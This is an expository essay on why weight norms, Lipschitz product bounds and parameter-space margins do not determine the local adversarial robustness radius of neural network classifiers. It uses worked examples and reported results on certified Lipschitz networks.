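# Why weight norms and other weight-space measures fail to predict the local robustness of neural networks

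## Local robustness and the quantities read from a network's weights

A neural network classifier is locally robust at an input if it assigns the same class to every other input within a stated distance. Trained networks often lack this property. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues observed that very small changes to an input can change a trained network's prediction. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir still described the cause of this sensitivity as unclear in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022).

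Determining how a network behaves around an input is difficult because infinitely many inputs lie nearby, and one has to search them or reason about all of them at once. Numbers computed from the network's parameters usually take much less computation. A weight-space measure is any number computed from the parameters or from perturbing them. Examples are norms, which measure how large the weights are, and flatness, which measures how little the loss (the error score that training reduces) rises when the weights change slightly. Local robustness is a function-space property, meaning that it depends only on which output the network gives for each input, so all parameter settings that compute the same function are equally robust. The question is when we can use a weight-space measure to infer how far a given input lies from the nearest input with a different decision.

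### The network, its decision and the robustness radius

A feed-forward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector, and applies an activation function to every entry of the result. In a ReLU network, the activation function is ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The final layer usually omits the activation function and outputs one score per class, and the decision is the class with the highest score. With two classes, a single score is enough, and its sign determines the decision. The weights and biases together are the network's parameters, often written θ.

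A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Its input space splits into regions, and in each region the network computes a linear function plus a constant. The same small change in input can therefore have quite different effects in different regions.

The robustness radius is the distance from an input to the nearest input with a different decision. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, write it for an input x₀ as

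ε* = inf { ε ≥ 0 : some x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε changes the decision }.

A proof that no such x exists within distance ε shows that the radius is at least ε. If an input changes the decision, the radius is at most that input's distance from x₀. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an attack that searches for such an input by repeated gradient steps, moving the candidate back inside the permitted distance whenever a step leaves it. A failed attack leaves the radius unknown, since a better search might have succeeded. Adversarial training is training on inputs that an attack has altered.

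The definition of local robustness includes a choice of distance. The two usual choices are the ℓ2 distance, which is ordinary Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single coordinate. In a greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels, an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 allows all 784 pixels to change by 0.1 at once. That change has an ℓ2 length of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, so an ℓ2 limit of 0.1 rules it out. "Robust at 0.1" therefore means little unless the distance is named. It is also not obvious that either distance is the right one. *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023), which studies boundary distance as a predictor of test performance, leaves open what a relevant distance would have to satisfy. It adds that current methods for finding points on the decision boundary are largely limited to ℓp distances, the family that includes ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

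### The linear classifier

For a linear classifier the radius has a short formula. Take the score f(x) = w·x + b, with the sign as the decision. A change δ to the input alters the score by w·δ, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the size of that alteration to ‖w‖‖δ‖. To bring the score to zero, δ must therefore have length at least |w·x + b|/‖w‖. A step of exactly that length, taken straight towards the boundary along w, is enough. So the ℓ2 robustness radius is

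|w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

With w = (3, 4), b = 0 and x = (1, 1), the score is 7, the norm is 5 and the radius is 7/5 = 1.4. The nearest boundary point is (0.16, −0.12), where the score is 3 × 0.16 − 4 × 0.12 = 0.

Doubling w and b raises the norm to 10 and the score to 14 but leaves the boundary, and therefore the radius, unchanged. Someone who knew only the norm might have expected the classifier to become more fragile. The radius can differ even between classifiers with the same norm: w = (4, −3) also has norm 5 and puts (1, 1) in the positive class, but its score there is 1 and its radius is 0.2. The score alone does not determine the radius either, since it doubled while the radius stayed the same. The radius is the score divided by the norm. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, note that for classifiers without a bias, the prediction depends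 only on the direction w/‖w‖.

The ℓ∞ radius divides the score by the sum of the absolute weights instead of their ℓ2 norm. If every coordinate may move by up to ε, the score can fall by up to ε(|3| + |4|) = 7ε, so the radius is 7/7 = 1. The general argument uses Hölder's inequality in place of Cauchy–Schwarz. Changing the distance can reverse a comparison between classifiers. The classifier with w = (1, 0) and b = 0.2 has radius 1.2 at (1, 1) under both distances, which makes it less robust than the first classifier in ℓ2 (1.2 against 1.4) and more robust in ℓ∞ (1.2 against 1). One therefore has to specify the norm and the distance before asking whether a weight norm predicts robustness.

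### Matrix norms and Lipschitz constants

Networks with several layers have weight matrices, and the size of a matrix can be measured in more than one way. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so it does not depend on how the entries are arranged. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Written as a single row, the weights (3, 4) have Frobenius norm 5 and spectral norm 5. If the same two numbers are on the diagonal of a 2 × 2 matrix with zeros elsewhere, the Frobenius norm is still 5 but the spectral norm is 4, because each entry now scales a separate coordinate and no vector is stretched by more than the larger entry.

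The path norm covers the whole network. Its simplest version multiplies the absolute weights along each path from an input coordinate to an output, then adds up the products.

A Lipschitz constant describes the function a network computes rather than its weight matrices. The global Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs, and a local Lipschitz constant is the same ratio restricted to a neighbourhood of one input. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a survey by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), explains that the constant of a single linear layer under the ℓ2 distance equals its spectral norm. For deeper networks, weight norms only give bounds on the constant, and norm-based robustness guarantees rely on these bounds. Some architectures have no finite global constant. Luo and colleagues give the example of dot-product self-attention,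 the central operation of transformer models, whose sensitivity grows with the size of the input.

A network small enough to check by hand shows how these quantities come apart. Let

f(x) = ReLU(3x₁) + ReLU(4x₂) − 3.5,

with the sign as the decision. The first weight matrix has 3 and 4 on its diagonal, and the second is the row (1, 1). The path norm is 3 + 4 = 7. The global Lipschitz constant is 5, reached where both coordinates are positive and the gradient is (3, 4). Elsewhere one or both ReLUs output zero and the gradient is smaller. At three inputs the arithmetic comes out as follows, with the local constant taken over a small ball around each input.

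| Input | Score | Local Lipschitz constant | ℓ2 robustness radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3.5 | 5 | 0.70 |
| (1, −1) | −0.5 | 3 | 0.17 |
| (−1, −1) | −3.5 | 0 | 1.88 |

The weights are the same in every row, so any number computed from the weights alone is also the same, but the radius varies by a factor of more than ten. The score does not explain this variation either, because it is equally far from zero at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while (−1, −1) is more than twice as far from the boundary.

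The last row also shows that a local Lipschitz constant cannot establish robustness beyond the neighbourhood over which it was computed. The output is constant near (−1, −1), so a Lipschitz constant computed there is zero and would give an infinite radius if it applied at every distance. However, a step of 1.88 leaves the flat region and reaches the boundary.

A weight norm is a single number for the whole network, while the radius varies from input to input. The norm alone could at most support a statement about inputs in general or a ranking of networks by their typical radius. Any claim about a particular input also requires at least the network's score at that input.

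### Output, input and parameter-space margins

Much of the confusion in this area arises because authors use the word "margin" for several different quantities. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) distinguishes between margins measured at the input, at a hidden layer, and at the output. Theorists who study training add a fourth, measured relative to the size of the parameters, and three of the four are relevant here.

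The output margin at an input is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. If a two-class network outputs a single score, the margin is that score, with its sign reversed if the correct class is the negative one. Computing the margin takes one pass through the network.

The input margin is the same quantity as the robustness radius. *The Missing Margin* (2023) formulates it as a constrained minimisation. For each class other than the predicted one, the method finds the closest point at which the two classes' scores tie, and it keeps the smallest of these distances. In practice, the search accepts a point as on the boundary once the two scores agree to within 10⁻³. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) also uses the smallest displacement that produces a tie, but approximates its length to first order, in effect as the gap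 between the scores divided by the length of that gap's gradient. For a linear classifier this approximation is exact and again gives 7/5. In the small ReLU network it is exact at (1, 1) and (1, −1) but useless at (−1, −1), where the gradient is zero.

A network can have a large output margin and still have a small input margin. *Noisy Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) attributes this to training, which targets the separation of classes at the network's output, whereas the input margin depends on where the decision boundary lies in input space. The two margins are linked by how strongly the network expands or contracts distances around the point. In the simplest case, doubling the linear classifier doubled the output margin but left the input margin unchanged.

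The parameter-space margin belongs to a network and its whole training set. It is the smallest output margin on the training set after one has fixed the norm of the parameters. Fixing the norm is necessary because many networks are homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all parameters by a positive number c multiplies the output by c^L for some fixed L. (For a fully connected ReLU network without biases, L is the number of layers.) Anyone could then inflate the output margins at will without changing a single decision. Lyu and Li remove this freedom by dividing:

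parameter-space margin = (smallest output margin on the training set) / ‖θ‖^L.

Vardi and colleagues state the optimisation problem the other way round, minimising ‖θ‖ while keeping every training output margin at 1 or more. For homogeneous networks, the two problems have the same optimal directions for θ.

With a linear classifier that has no bias and makes no training errors, L is 1 and the formula reduces to the smallest value of |w·x|/‖w‖ over the training inputs, which is the smallest input margin. Maximising the margin in parameter space is then the same as maximising robustness on the training set. In a deep network, this equivalence no longer follows from the algebra, because ‖θ‖^L is not the rate at which the output changes with the input. Proofs and experiments are needed to determine whether a large parameter-space margin still keeps inputs away from the boundary.

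There is also no single parameter-space margin. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) shows that steepest descent, the family of training methods that includes gradient descent, has a different margin problem for each norm on the parameters. Ordinary gradient descent corresponds to the ℓ2 norm, coordinate descent to ℓ1, and sign gradient descent to ℓ∞. A statement that a network has a large margin may therefore be ambiguous about both the space and the norm in which the margin was measured.

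### Bayesian networks and their two kinds of robustness

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over weight settings, rather than the single setting of an ordinary network. It starts from a prior, which is chosen before seeing any data. Training data then reweight the settings by how probable they make the observed labels, which gives the posterior, p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w). To classify an input, one averages the class probabilities over the posterior and picks the class with the highest average. The exact posterior generally can't be computed for neural networks, so in practice people use samples or fit a simpler distribution to it, and any claim about robustness then concerns that approximation.

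*Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) defines two separate local robustness properties. Let T be the set of inputs within the stated distance and S the set of acceptable outputs.

- Probabilistic robustness is the posterior probability that a network drawn at random gives an acceptable output on all of T: Prob(f^w(x) ∈ S for all x in T), with w drawn from p(w | D).
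- Decision robustness holds if the decision made from the averaged prediction is acceptable for all x in T.

Probabilistic robustness is a number between 0 and 1, while decision robustness either holds or does not. *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) estimates probabilistic robustness by sampling from the posterior, since each sample is an ordinary network that standard methods can analyze. *BNN-DP* (2023) addresses decision robustness.

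Probabilistic robustness and decision robustness are not interchangeable, as made-up examples with two classes show. Suppose three networks have equal posterior probability. Each gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 throughout T, except in a small patch where it gives 0.2, and the patches do not overlap. Every network fails somewhere, so probabilistic robustness is 0. The averaged probability never falls below (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2)/3 ≈ 0.67, so the decision is robust. Now suppose that networks carrying 60% of the posterior give the correct class 0.55 everywhere in T, while the other 40% drop to 0.05 at one shared input. Probabilistic robustness is 0.6, but the average at that input is 0.35 and the decision changes. Probabilistic robustness guarantees a robust decision only when every network in the posterior gives the correct class the higher probability throughout T, because the average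 then does too.

In the Bayesian setting, Wicker and colleagues show that probabilistic robustness equals the posterior probability of the set of weights whose networks behave acceptably on all of T. This is a probability over weights, but the set is defined by the networks' behaviour on T, and the norm of the weights is a poor guide to that behaviour. For example, suppose T contains all inputs within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 from (1, 1). Linear classifiers with w = (3, 4) and w = (4, −3) both have norm 5, but only the first belongs to the set, since its radius is 1.4 and the second's is 0.2.

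## The case that small or constrained weights make a network robust

For a linear classifier, the robustness radius is the score divided by the weight norm, so at a given score, smaller weights mean a larger radius. Part of this carries over to deep networks, because the norms of the weight matrices limit how fast the output can change. If the output changes slowly, only a large change to the input can overturn a clear decision. The idea goes back to the first work on adversarial examples in deep networks. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), Szegedy and colleagues treated the network as a chain of operators, bounded how much each could amplify a perturbation, and found that the bounds were very large.

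### From layer norms to a guaranteed radius

Take two inputs x and x′ and follow them through the network. A linear layer sends them to Wx + b and Wx′ + b. The bias cancels in the difference, which is W(x − x′), and the length of this difference is at most ‖W‖₂‖x − x′‖, where ‖W‖₂ is the spectral norm. ReLU can't push the two signals further apart, because |max(0, s) − max(0, t)| ≤ |s − t| for any numbers s and t. Functions with this property are 1-Lipschitz. The distance between the signals therefore grows by a factor of at most ‖W₁‖₂ in the first layer, at most ‖W₂‖₂ in the second, and so on. For a network with K layers this gives the product bound on the Lipschitz constant L:

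L ≤ ‖W₁‖₂ × ‖W₂‖₂ × … × ‖W_K‖₂.

Luo and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant of two functions applied in succession is at most the product of their individual Lipschitz constants.

The bound also gives a reason to expect weight decay, which penalises the sum of squared weights during training, to improve robustness. A matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its Frobenius norm. If S is the sum of all squared entries in the K weight matrices, the product of their Frobenius norms is at most (S/K)^(K/2), by the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. A small sum of squared weights therefore guarantees a small Lipschitz constant. For the network f(x) = ReLU(3x₁) + ReLU(4x₂) − 3.5, the two spectral norms are 4 and √2, so the product bound is 5.66, against a true constant of 5. The sum of squares is 27, which gives a weaker bound of 13.5.

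Getting from L to a robustness radius takes one more step. Suppose class y has the highest score at x, and let j be any other class. A perturbation δ can change the decision to j only by bringing the difference between the two scores down to zero. That difference is the inner product of the score vector with a vector that has 1 in position y, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, and this second vector has length √2. The perturbation moves the score vector by at most L‖δ‖, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it changes the difference by at most √2·L‖δ‖. The decision can't change while this quantity is smaller than the output margin. Hence, in the ℓ2 distance,

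robustness radius ≥ (output margin) / (√2·L).

Any upper bound on L can replace it in the formula. If the output margin is 2 and three layers each have spectral norm 2, L is at most 8 and the radius is at least 2/(√2 × 8) ≈ 0.177. With the same margin and three layers of norm 1, the guaranteed radius would be about 1.41. This is the strongest simple argument for small weights, and computing the radius takes only one pass through the network once the norms are known. Brau and colleagues also extend the formula to other ℓp distances. For ℓ∞, L must be measured in that distance, and the √2 becomes 2.

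This argument depends on the margin staying the same. Halving all three matrices in a network without biases divides the scores by eight. The margin falls from 2 to 0.25, L is now at most 1, and the guaranteed radius is again 0.177. Defenders of weight norms therefore have to argue for weights that are small relative to the output margin.

In a two-class network with a single score, the √2 drops out and the guaranteed radius is |f(x)|/L. With the product bound of 5.66, the small ReLU network has guaranteed radii of 0.62 at (1, 1), 0.09 at (1, −1) and 0.62 at (−1, −1). The true radii are 0.70, 0.17 and 1.88, so all three guarantees are valid, and the first is fairly close. Brau and colleagues point out that such a guarantee concerns the stability of a decision, not its correctness. If the network confidently misclassifies x, it is guaranteed to assign the same wrong class to every input within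 the guaranteed radius.

### Spectral norms and robustness on unseen data

The same norms appear in bounds on how often a network will fail on data it has not seen. Robust generalization is the extent to which robustness on the training set carries over to new inputs. It is often poor: the gap between the two can reach 50% on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, according to earlier experiments that Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023) cite in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*. Their own bound rests on a quantity called spectral complexity, which for a network with d layers is

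Φ = (∏ ‖Wᵢ‖₂²) × Σ (‖Wᵢ‖_F² / ‖Wᵢ‖₂²).

The first factor is the square of the product bound. Each term of the sum is 1 for a matrix that acts on only one direction, and grows as the matrix acts on more directions with similar strength.

Let R₀ be the probability that a new input has some point within ℓ2 distance ε that the network misclassifies. Let R̂_γ be the share of training inputs that have some point within ε where the output margin is γ or less. For ReLU networks without biases, Xiao and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − p over the draw of m training examples,

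R₀ − R̂_γ ≤ O( √[ ((B + ε)² d² h ln(dh) Φ + ln(dm/p)) / (γ² m) ] ),

where h limits the width of the layers and B limits the length of the inputs. Apart from ε, this is the bound that was already known for ordinary test error.

The proof compares the network with copies whose weights differ slightly. If small changes to the weights hardly move the outputs, the network can't be too sensitive to its particular training set, and the spectral norms limit how far the outputs move. Attacks complicate this comparison because the worst perturbation for the original network may differ from the worst one for the copy. Earlier proofs handled this with extra assumptions, such as that the gradient of the loss never falls below some positive value near the data. Xiao and colleagues avoid these assumptions by showing that the limit on output changes still holds when each network is attacked with its own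 worst perturbation. It holds because the two worst-case margins can't differ by more than the largest difference between the networks' margins anywhere in the permitted ball.

Such a bound does not give a radius for any particular input. Suppose 4% of training inputs fail at margin γ and the right-hand side comes to 6%. Then at most 10% of new inputs are misclassified or have a misclassified point within ε, but the result does not identify which ones. Establishing the 4% also requires examining the neighbourhood of each training input. The scale problem returns as well, because halving the matrices of a three-layer network divides both Φ and γ² by 64. A large Φ makes the bound uninformative but does not imply that the network is fragile. Xiao and colleagues suggest that differences in Φ probably contribute to the large robust generalization gap seen in practice. Their theorem is consistent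 with this hypothesis but does not establish it.

### Training choices that change the weights

Experiments are needed to show whether training methods that lead to smaller weights also produce more robust networks. In *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023) compared three optimizers on seven benchmark datasets. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) applies one step size to all weights, while Adam and RMSProp adapt the step for each weight to the size of its recent gradients. For each optimizer, they tried a wide range of learning rates, kept the model with the best validation accuracy and averaged the results over three training runs. Accuracy on unaltered test inputs (clean accuracy) differed little, but the SGD networks were always the most accurate under Gaussian noise, ℓ2 attacks and ℓ∞ attacks.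 Additional experiments with vision transformers and an audio dataset gave similar results.

Their explanation starts from parts of the input that hardly matter for the task. Removing certain frequencies from natural images barely affects test accuracy, so training does little to constrain how a network uses them. They show that a linear regression model is less robust to ℓ2 perturbations when its weight norm is larger. With a three-dimensional input, gradient descent also reaches a smaller norm than sign gradient descent, a simplified stand-in for Adam and RMSProp.

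Suppose, for example, that a linear regression model is trained on data whose second input coordinate is always zero. The weights (1, 0) and (1, 3) then fit equally well, but moving that coordinate by 0.1 changes the second model's output by 0.3 and does not change the first model's output. The norm is informative here because regression targets fix the scale of the output, whereas a classifier's scores have no fixed scale.

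For deep networks, Ma and colleagues report that Adam and RMSProp often lead to larger Lipschitz constants than SGD. This fits the product-bound argument. But changing the optimizer also changes much else about the trained network, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference in robustness is due to the Lipschitz constant.

Batch normalization is a second case. During training, it subtracts the mean over the current batch of examples from each neuron's input and divides by the standard deviation, which usually makes training faster. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues trained convolutional networks with and without it and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD (*Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, 2019). Each cell in the table shows the accuracy in per cent without batch normalization, then with it. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

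| Network and dataset | Clean | ℓ∞ PGD | ℓ2 PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG8, SVHN | 92.6 → 94.5 | 27.1 → 10 | 22.0 → 1.6 |
| VGG8, CIFAR-10 | 87.9 → 88.7 | 52.9 → 35.7 | 65.6 → 59.7 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 94.6 → 95.9 | 20.3 → 14.9 | 9.4 → 8.3 |

Batch normalization raised clean accuracy slightly in every row and lowered accuracy under attack, sometimes drastically. The pattern was similar in publicly available VGG networks for ImageNet, a much larger photograph dataset, where the versions with batch normalization lost 9 to 11 percentage points more top-5 accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD than the versions without it.

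Other researchers had observed that networks with higher-dimensional inputs tend to be more vulnerable, but this relationship disappeared when Galloway and colleagues replaced batch normalization with weight decay. Of their results, this one bears most directly on weight norms, and it is decent evidence that penalising large weights can matter for robustness. The table is weaker evidence for the same claim, since removing batch normalization changes training in several ways at once, and the researchers say they did not intend their attacks as a formal security evaluation. Norms from batch-normalized networks are also hard to interpret. At test time a batch-normalized layer is again a linear map, but its matrix includes the division by the standard deviation, which a norm computed from W alone leaves out.

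Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, go back to the weights a network has before training. They mainly study graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph using each node's features and those of its neighbours. Their measure of adversarial risk is the expected size of the largest output change that an attacker can cause within a budget ε. For attacks on node features, they prove that this risk is at most

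ε × c × ∏ (2ᵗ‖W₀‖ + 2ᵗ⁺¹‖W_*‖),

where the product runs over the layers, t is the number of training epochs, W₀ is a layer's initial matrix, W_* is the local optimum that gradient descent approaches, and c depends on the graph. This is a product bound in which a limit on the norm after t epochs stands in for the norm itself. If the initial weights come from a Gaussian distribution, a larger mean or variance raises the bound. They extend the analysis to other deep networks and report robustness gaps of up to 50% between initialization schemes.

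The formula is of little use as a numerical guarantee. With ‖W₀‖ = ‖W_*‖ = 1 and ten epochs, each layer contributes a factor of 3,072. Ennadir and colleagues note that 2ᵗ can be replaced by (1 + ηs)ᵗ, where η is the learning rate and s limits how quickly the loss gradient changes. If ηs is 0.01, that term is about 1.1 after ten epochs instead of 1,024. Even then, the fact that an upper bound rises with the initial norm doesn't prove that the actual risk does, so most of the support for the claim has to come from the experiments. The bound is also smallest when all initial weights are zero, which usually prevents the network from learning well.

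These studies compare a handful of training recipes, which leaves open whether norms can rank a large and varied set of networks by robustness.

### Networks built so that the bound is close to the truth

In ordinary trained networks, the product bound tends to be far above the true Lipschitz constant, so the guaranteed radius is very small. The bound is exact only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most, and the activation functions in between leave it intact. There is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce this. The best case for constrained weights therefore starts with a different kind of network.

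A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I. In that case

‖W(x − x′)‖² = (x − x′)ᵀWᵀW(x − x′) = ‖x − x′‖²,

so the layer preserves every distance. No direction is stretched more than another, and the question of alignment between layers goes away. A stack of such layers with 1-Lipschitz activations has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and the guaranteed radius is the output margin divided by √2.

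An ordinary gradient step would destroy orthogonality, so training needs a way to maintain it. Parseval networks add a penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖_F² to the loss, which keeps the matrices near orthogonal without an exact guarantee. Other methods train an unconstrained matrix θ and compute the layer's weights from it with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix, such as exp(θ − θᵀ). In two dimensions, this formula gives a rotation by an angle that depends on θ. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) moves the weights along the surface of orthogonal matrices at each update and corrects the accumulated rounding error once per epoch. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) distinguishes orthogonal layers from two looser alternatives, which are layers that only satisfy ‖Wx‖ ≤ ‖x‖ and methods that estimate each layer's Lipschitz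 constant during training and penalise it.

The activation function matters as well. ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, but it can erase differences between inputs. For example, it maps both (−1, 2) and (−3, 2) to (0, 2). *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) introduced GroupSort, which divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. The version with groups of two, called MaxMin, maps the same inputs to (2, −1) and (2, −3), which are still a distance of 2 apart. Locally, GroupSort only reorders its inputs, so it preserves the length of gradients passing through it. ReLU networks under the same norm constraints can't represent the absolute value function without shrinking the gradient somewhere.

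Theoretical results suggest that such constraints still leave the network enough freedom. Norm-constrained GroupSort networks can approximate any Lipschitz function with a single output, although Brau and colleagues caution that the proof concerns ℓ∞ and doesn't immediately transfer to ℓ2. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) establishes a similar result for residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input, using only ReLU activations. Brau and colleagues know of no such theorem for functions with several outputs, which include most classifiers. *LiST* (2026) reports that, in practice, a rigid Lipschitz constraint often prevents networks from producing the large margins that certification needs.

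A constraint on the weights does not create those margins. A 1-Lipschitz network trained without regard to margins may have guaranteed radii that are valid but all close to zero. Designers therefore use losses that penalise a training input whenever its output margin falls below √2·L·ε for the target distance ε. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-56 has an output margin of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image, but the margin falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network has a guaranteed radius of about 0.24 on the same image, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

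For a two-class network with a 1-Lipschitz score f, |f(x)| never exceeds the distance from x to the decision boundary, so it is a guaranteed lower bound on the robustness radius. In the ideal case, where the gradient of f has length exactly 1 around the boundary, the bound equals the radius near the boundary. Researchers have designed signed distance classifiers with this property in mind, and for such a classifier |f(x)| is the robustness radius.

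Using the input as well as the weights can also tighten the bound. *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) first computes the range of values that each ReLU can receive when the input moves within the permitted ball. A ReLU that outputs zero throughout that range can't transmit any change, so the method deletes its row from the weight matrix before it and its column from the matrix after it. The product of the reduced matrices' spectral norms bounds the local Lipschitz constant and never exceeds the global product.

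In the small ReLU network, the second ReLU receives only negative values within a ball of radius 0.2 around the input (1, −1). Deleting it leaves layers with norms 3 and 1, so the bound falls from 5.66 to 3. The guaranteed radius then rises from 0.09 to 0.5/3 ≈ 0.17, which is the exact radius.

Huang and colleagues included this calculation in training so that the network could learn to tighten its own bound. They also capped each ReLU at a learned maximum, since a neuron that stays at its cap transmits no change either. This let them remove more than 45% of the rows and columns. On CIFAR-10, they verified 54.3% of test images at an ℓ2 distance of 36/255 with ReLU and 60.7% with MaxMin.

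### Certified accuracy and what it costs

Researchers usually evaluate these networks by certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least a given distance. This is a lower bound on the share that is both correctly classified and robust at that distance, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing as the two leading approaches for the ℓ2 distance. Randomized smoothing classifies by majority vote over noisy copies of the input and gives probabilistic guarantees.

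Hu and colleagues report some of the best recent results for Lipschitz networks. Their LipNeXt networks had 256 million parameters in the rows without generated images and 512 million in the rows with them. All values are percentages. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes and Tiny-ImageNet has 200.

| Dataset and training data | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
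|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 with generated images | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-100 with generated images | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |

The distances are small. With pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an ℓ2 distance of 36/255 is about 0.14. An attacker who spreads this distance evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by less than one of the 255 steps of intensity, but could instead change a single colour value by 36 steps.

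How much clean accuracy a Lipschitz network loses depends on the data available. The batch-normalized WideResNet that Galloway and colleagues trained in 2019 reached 95.9% on CIFAR-10, about 11 points above the LipNeXt network trained without generated images. Training on generated images, with a network twice as large, reduces the difference to about 3 points. On ImageNet, a LipNeXt network with two billion parameters reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a distance of 36/255. When Hu and colleagues trained the same architecture for a distance of 1, roughly seven times as large, clean accuracy fell to 41.0%. Certified accuracy at that distance was 22.4%, well above the 14.2% of the best earlier Lipschitz network in their comparison. LipNeXt has no attention layers, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional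 networks.

These results are the best support for the idea that controlling weights can secure local robustness. But in a 1-Lipschitz network, the product bound is 1 whatever weights training finds, and such networks can still differ in robustness. In the comparison by Hu and colleagues, two earlier 1-Lipschitz designs for CIFAR-10, Cayley and AOL, have similar clean accuracies of 74.6% and 71.6%, but their certified accuracies at a radius of 108/255 are 32.1% and 49.0%. Since L is fixed at 1 in the certificate, the difference must come from the output margins. Constraining the norms makes it possible to convert a margin into a radius, but the norms then no longer distinguish one network from another.

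The guarantee also depends on computing the norms correctly. A common algorithm, power iteration, approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping it early understates L and overstates the radius. Brau and colleagues describe a formal analysis by Tobler and colleagues of the reference software for GloRo, a method for training certified networks. In one demonstration, the software certified 98.42% of the test images in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, at a distance of 1.58, but attacks found more adversarial examples within that distance than would be possible if the figure were correct. Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonium*, a software library of orthogonal and 1-Lipschitz layers, also report that their tests found critical errors in existing implementations.

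## The case that weight measures do not determine behaviour near an input

If the weight norms are small relative to the output margin, the input must be far from the decision boundary, but large norms don't show that it is close. Comparing the norms of two networks also doesn't reliably show which is more robust, because networks can compute the same function with very different norms, and their robustness radii can differ greatly even when their norms are identical.

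### One function, many norms

A ReLU network with a single hidden unit, f(x) = v·ReLU(wx), has a squared weight norm of w² + v², which is 2 when w = v = 1. Multiplying w by 10 and dividing v by 10 raises the squared norm to 100.01, but the output is then 0.1·ReLU(10x), which still equals ReLU(x) for every x because ReLU(ct) = c·ReLU(t) for any positive c.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, call two parameter settings observationally equivalent if they give the same output for every input. In a multi-layer ReLU network without biases, one can produce an equivalent setting by multiplying each layer's weights by a positive factor, provided the factors' product is 1. If the network has biases, each layer's bias must also be multiplied by the product of the factors up to and including that layer. This rescaling can change the weight norm, but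 the robustness radius at every input stays the same.

Rescaling whole layers in this way changes the sum of squared weights but not the product of the spectral norms, so the product bound on the Lipschitz constant stays the same. Rescaling individual hidden units can change the bound. The earlier network f(x) = ReLU(3x₁) + ReLU(4x₂) − 3.5 has layers diag(3, 4) and (1, 1) and a product bound of 5.66. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 changes the layers to diag(30, 4) and (0.1, 1) and raises the bound to 30.15. If the original incoming weights are instead divided by 3 and 4, and the outgoing weights multiplied by 3 and 4, the layers become diag(1, 1) and (3, 4) and the bound falls to 5, which is the true constant. The same function can therefore have any product bound from 5 upwards. Its path norm is 7 in every version, because the factors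 cancel along each path.

The two hidden units in this network can also be swapped, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, without changing the function or any of the norms. The swap moves the weights a distance of √50 ≈ 7.1, which is more than the combined Frobenius norm of the weight matrices, √27 ≈ 5.2. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 orderings that all give the same function. A measure based on distances between weights, such as how far training has moved them from their initial values, can therefore have different values for the same function.

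Batch normalization also allows the norm of the weights in front of it to take almost any positive value without noticeably changing the output. Multiplying those weights by 10 also multiplies the mean that it subtracts and the standard deviation that it divides by, so the factor cancels. The cancellation is very slightly inexact in practice because implementations add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero.

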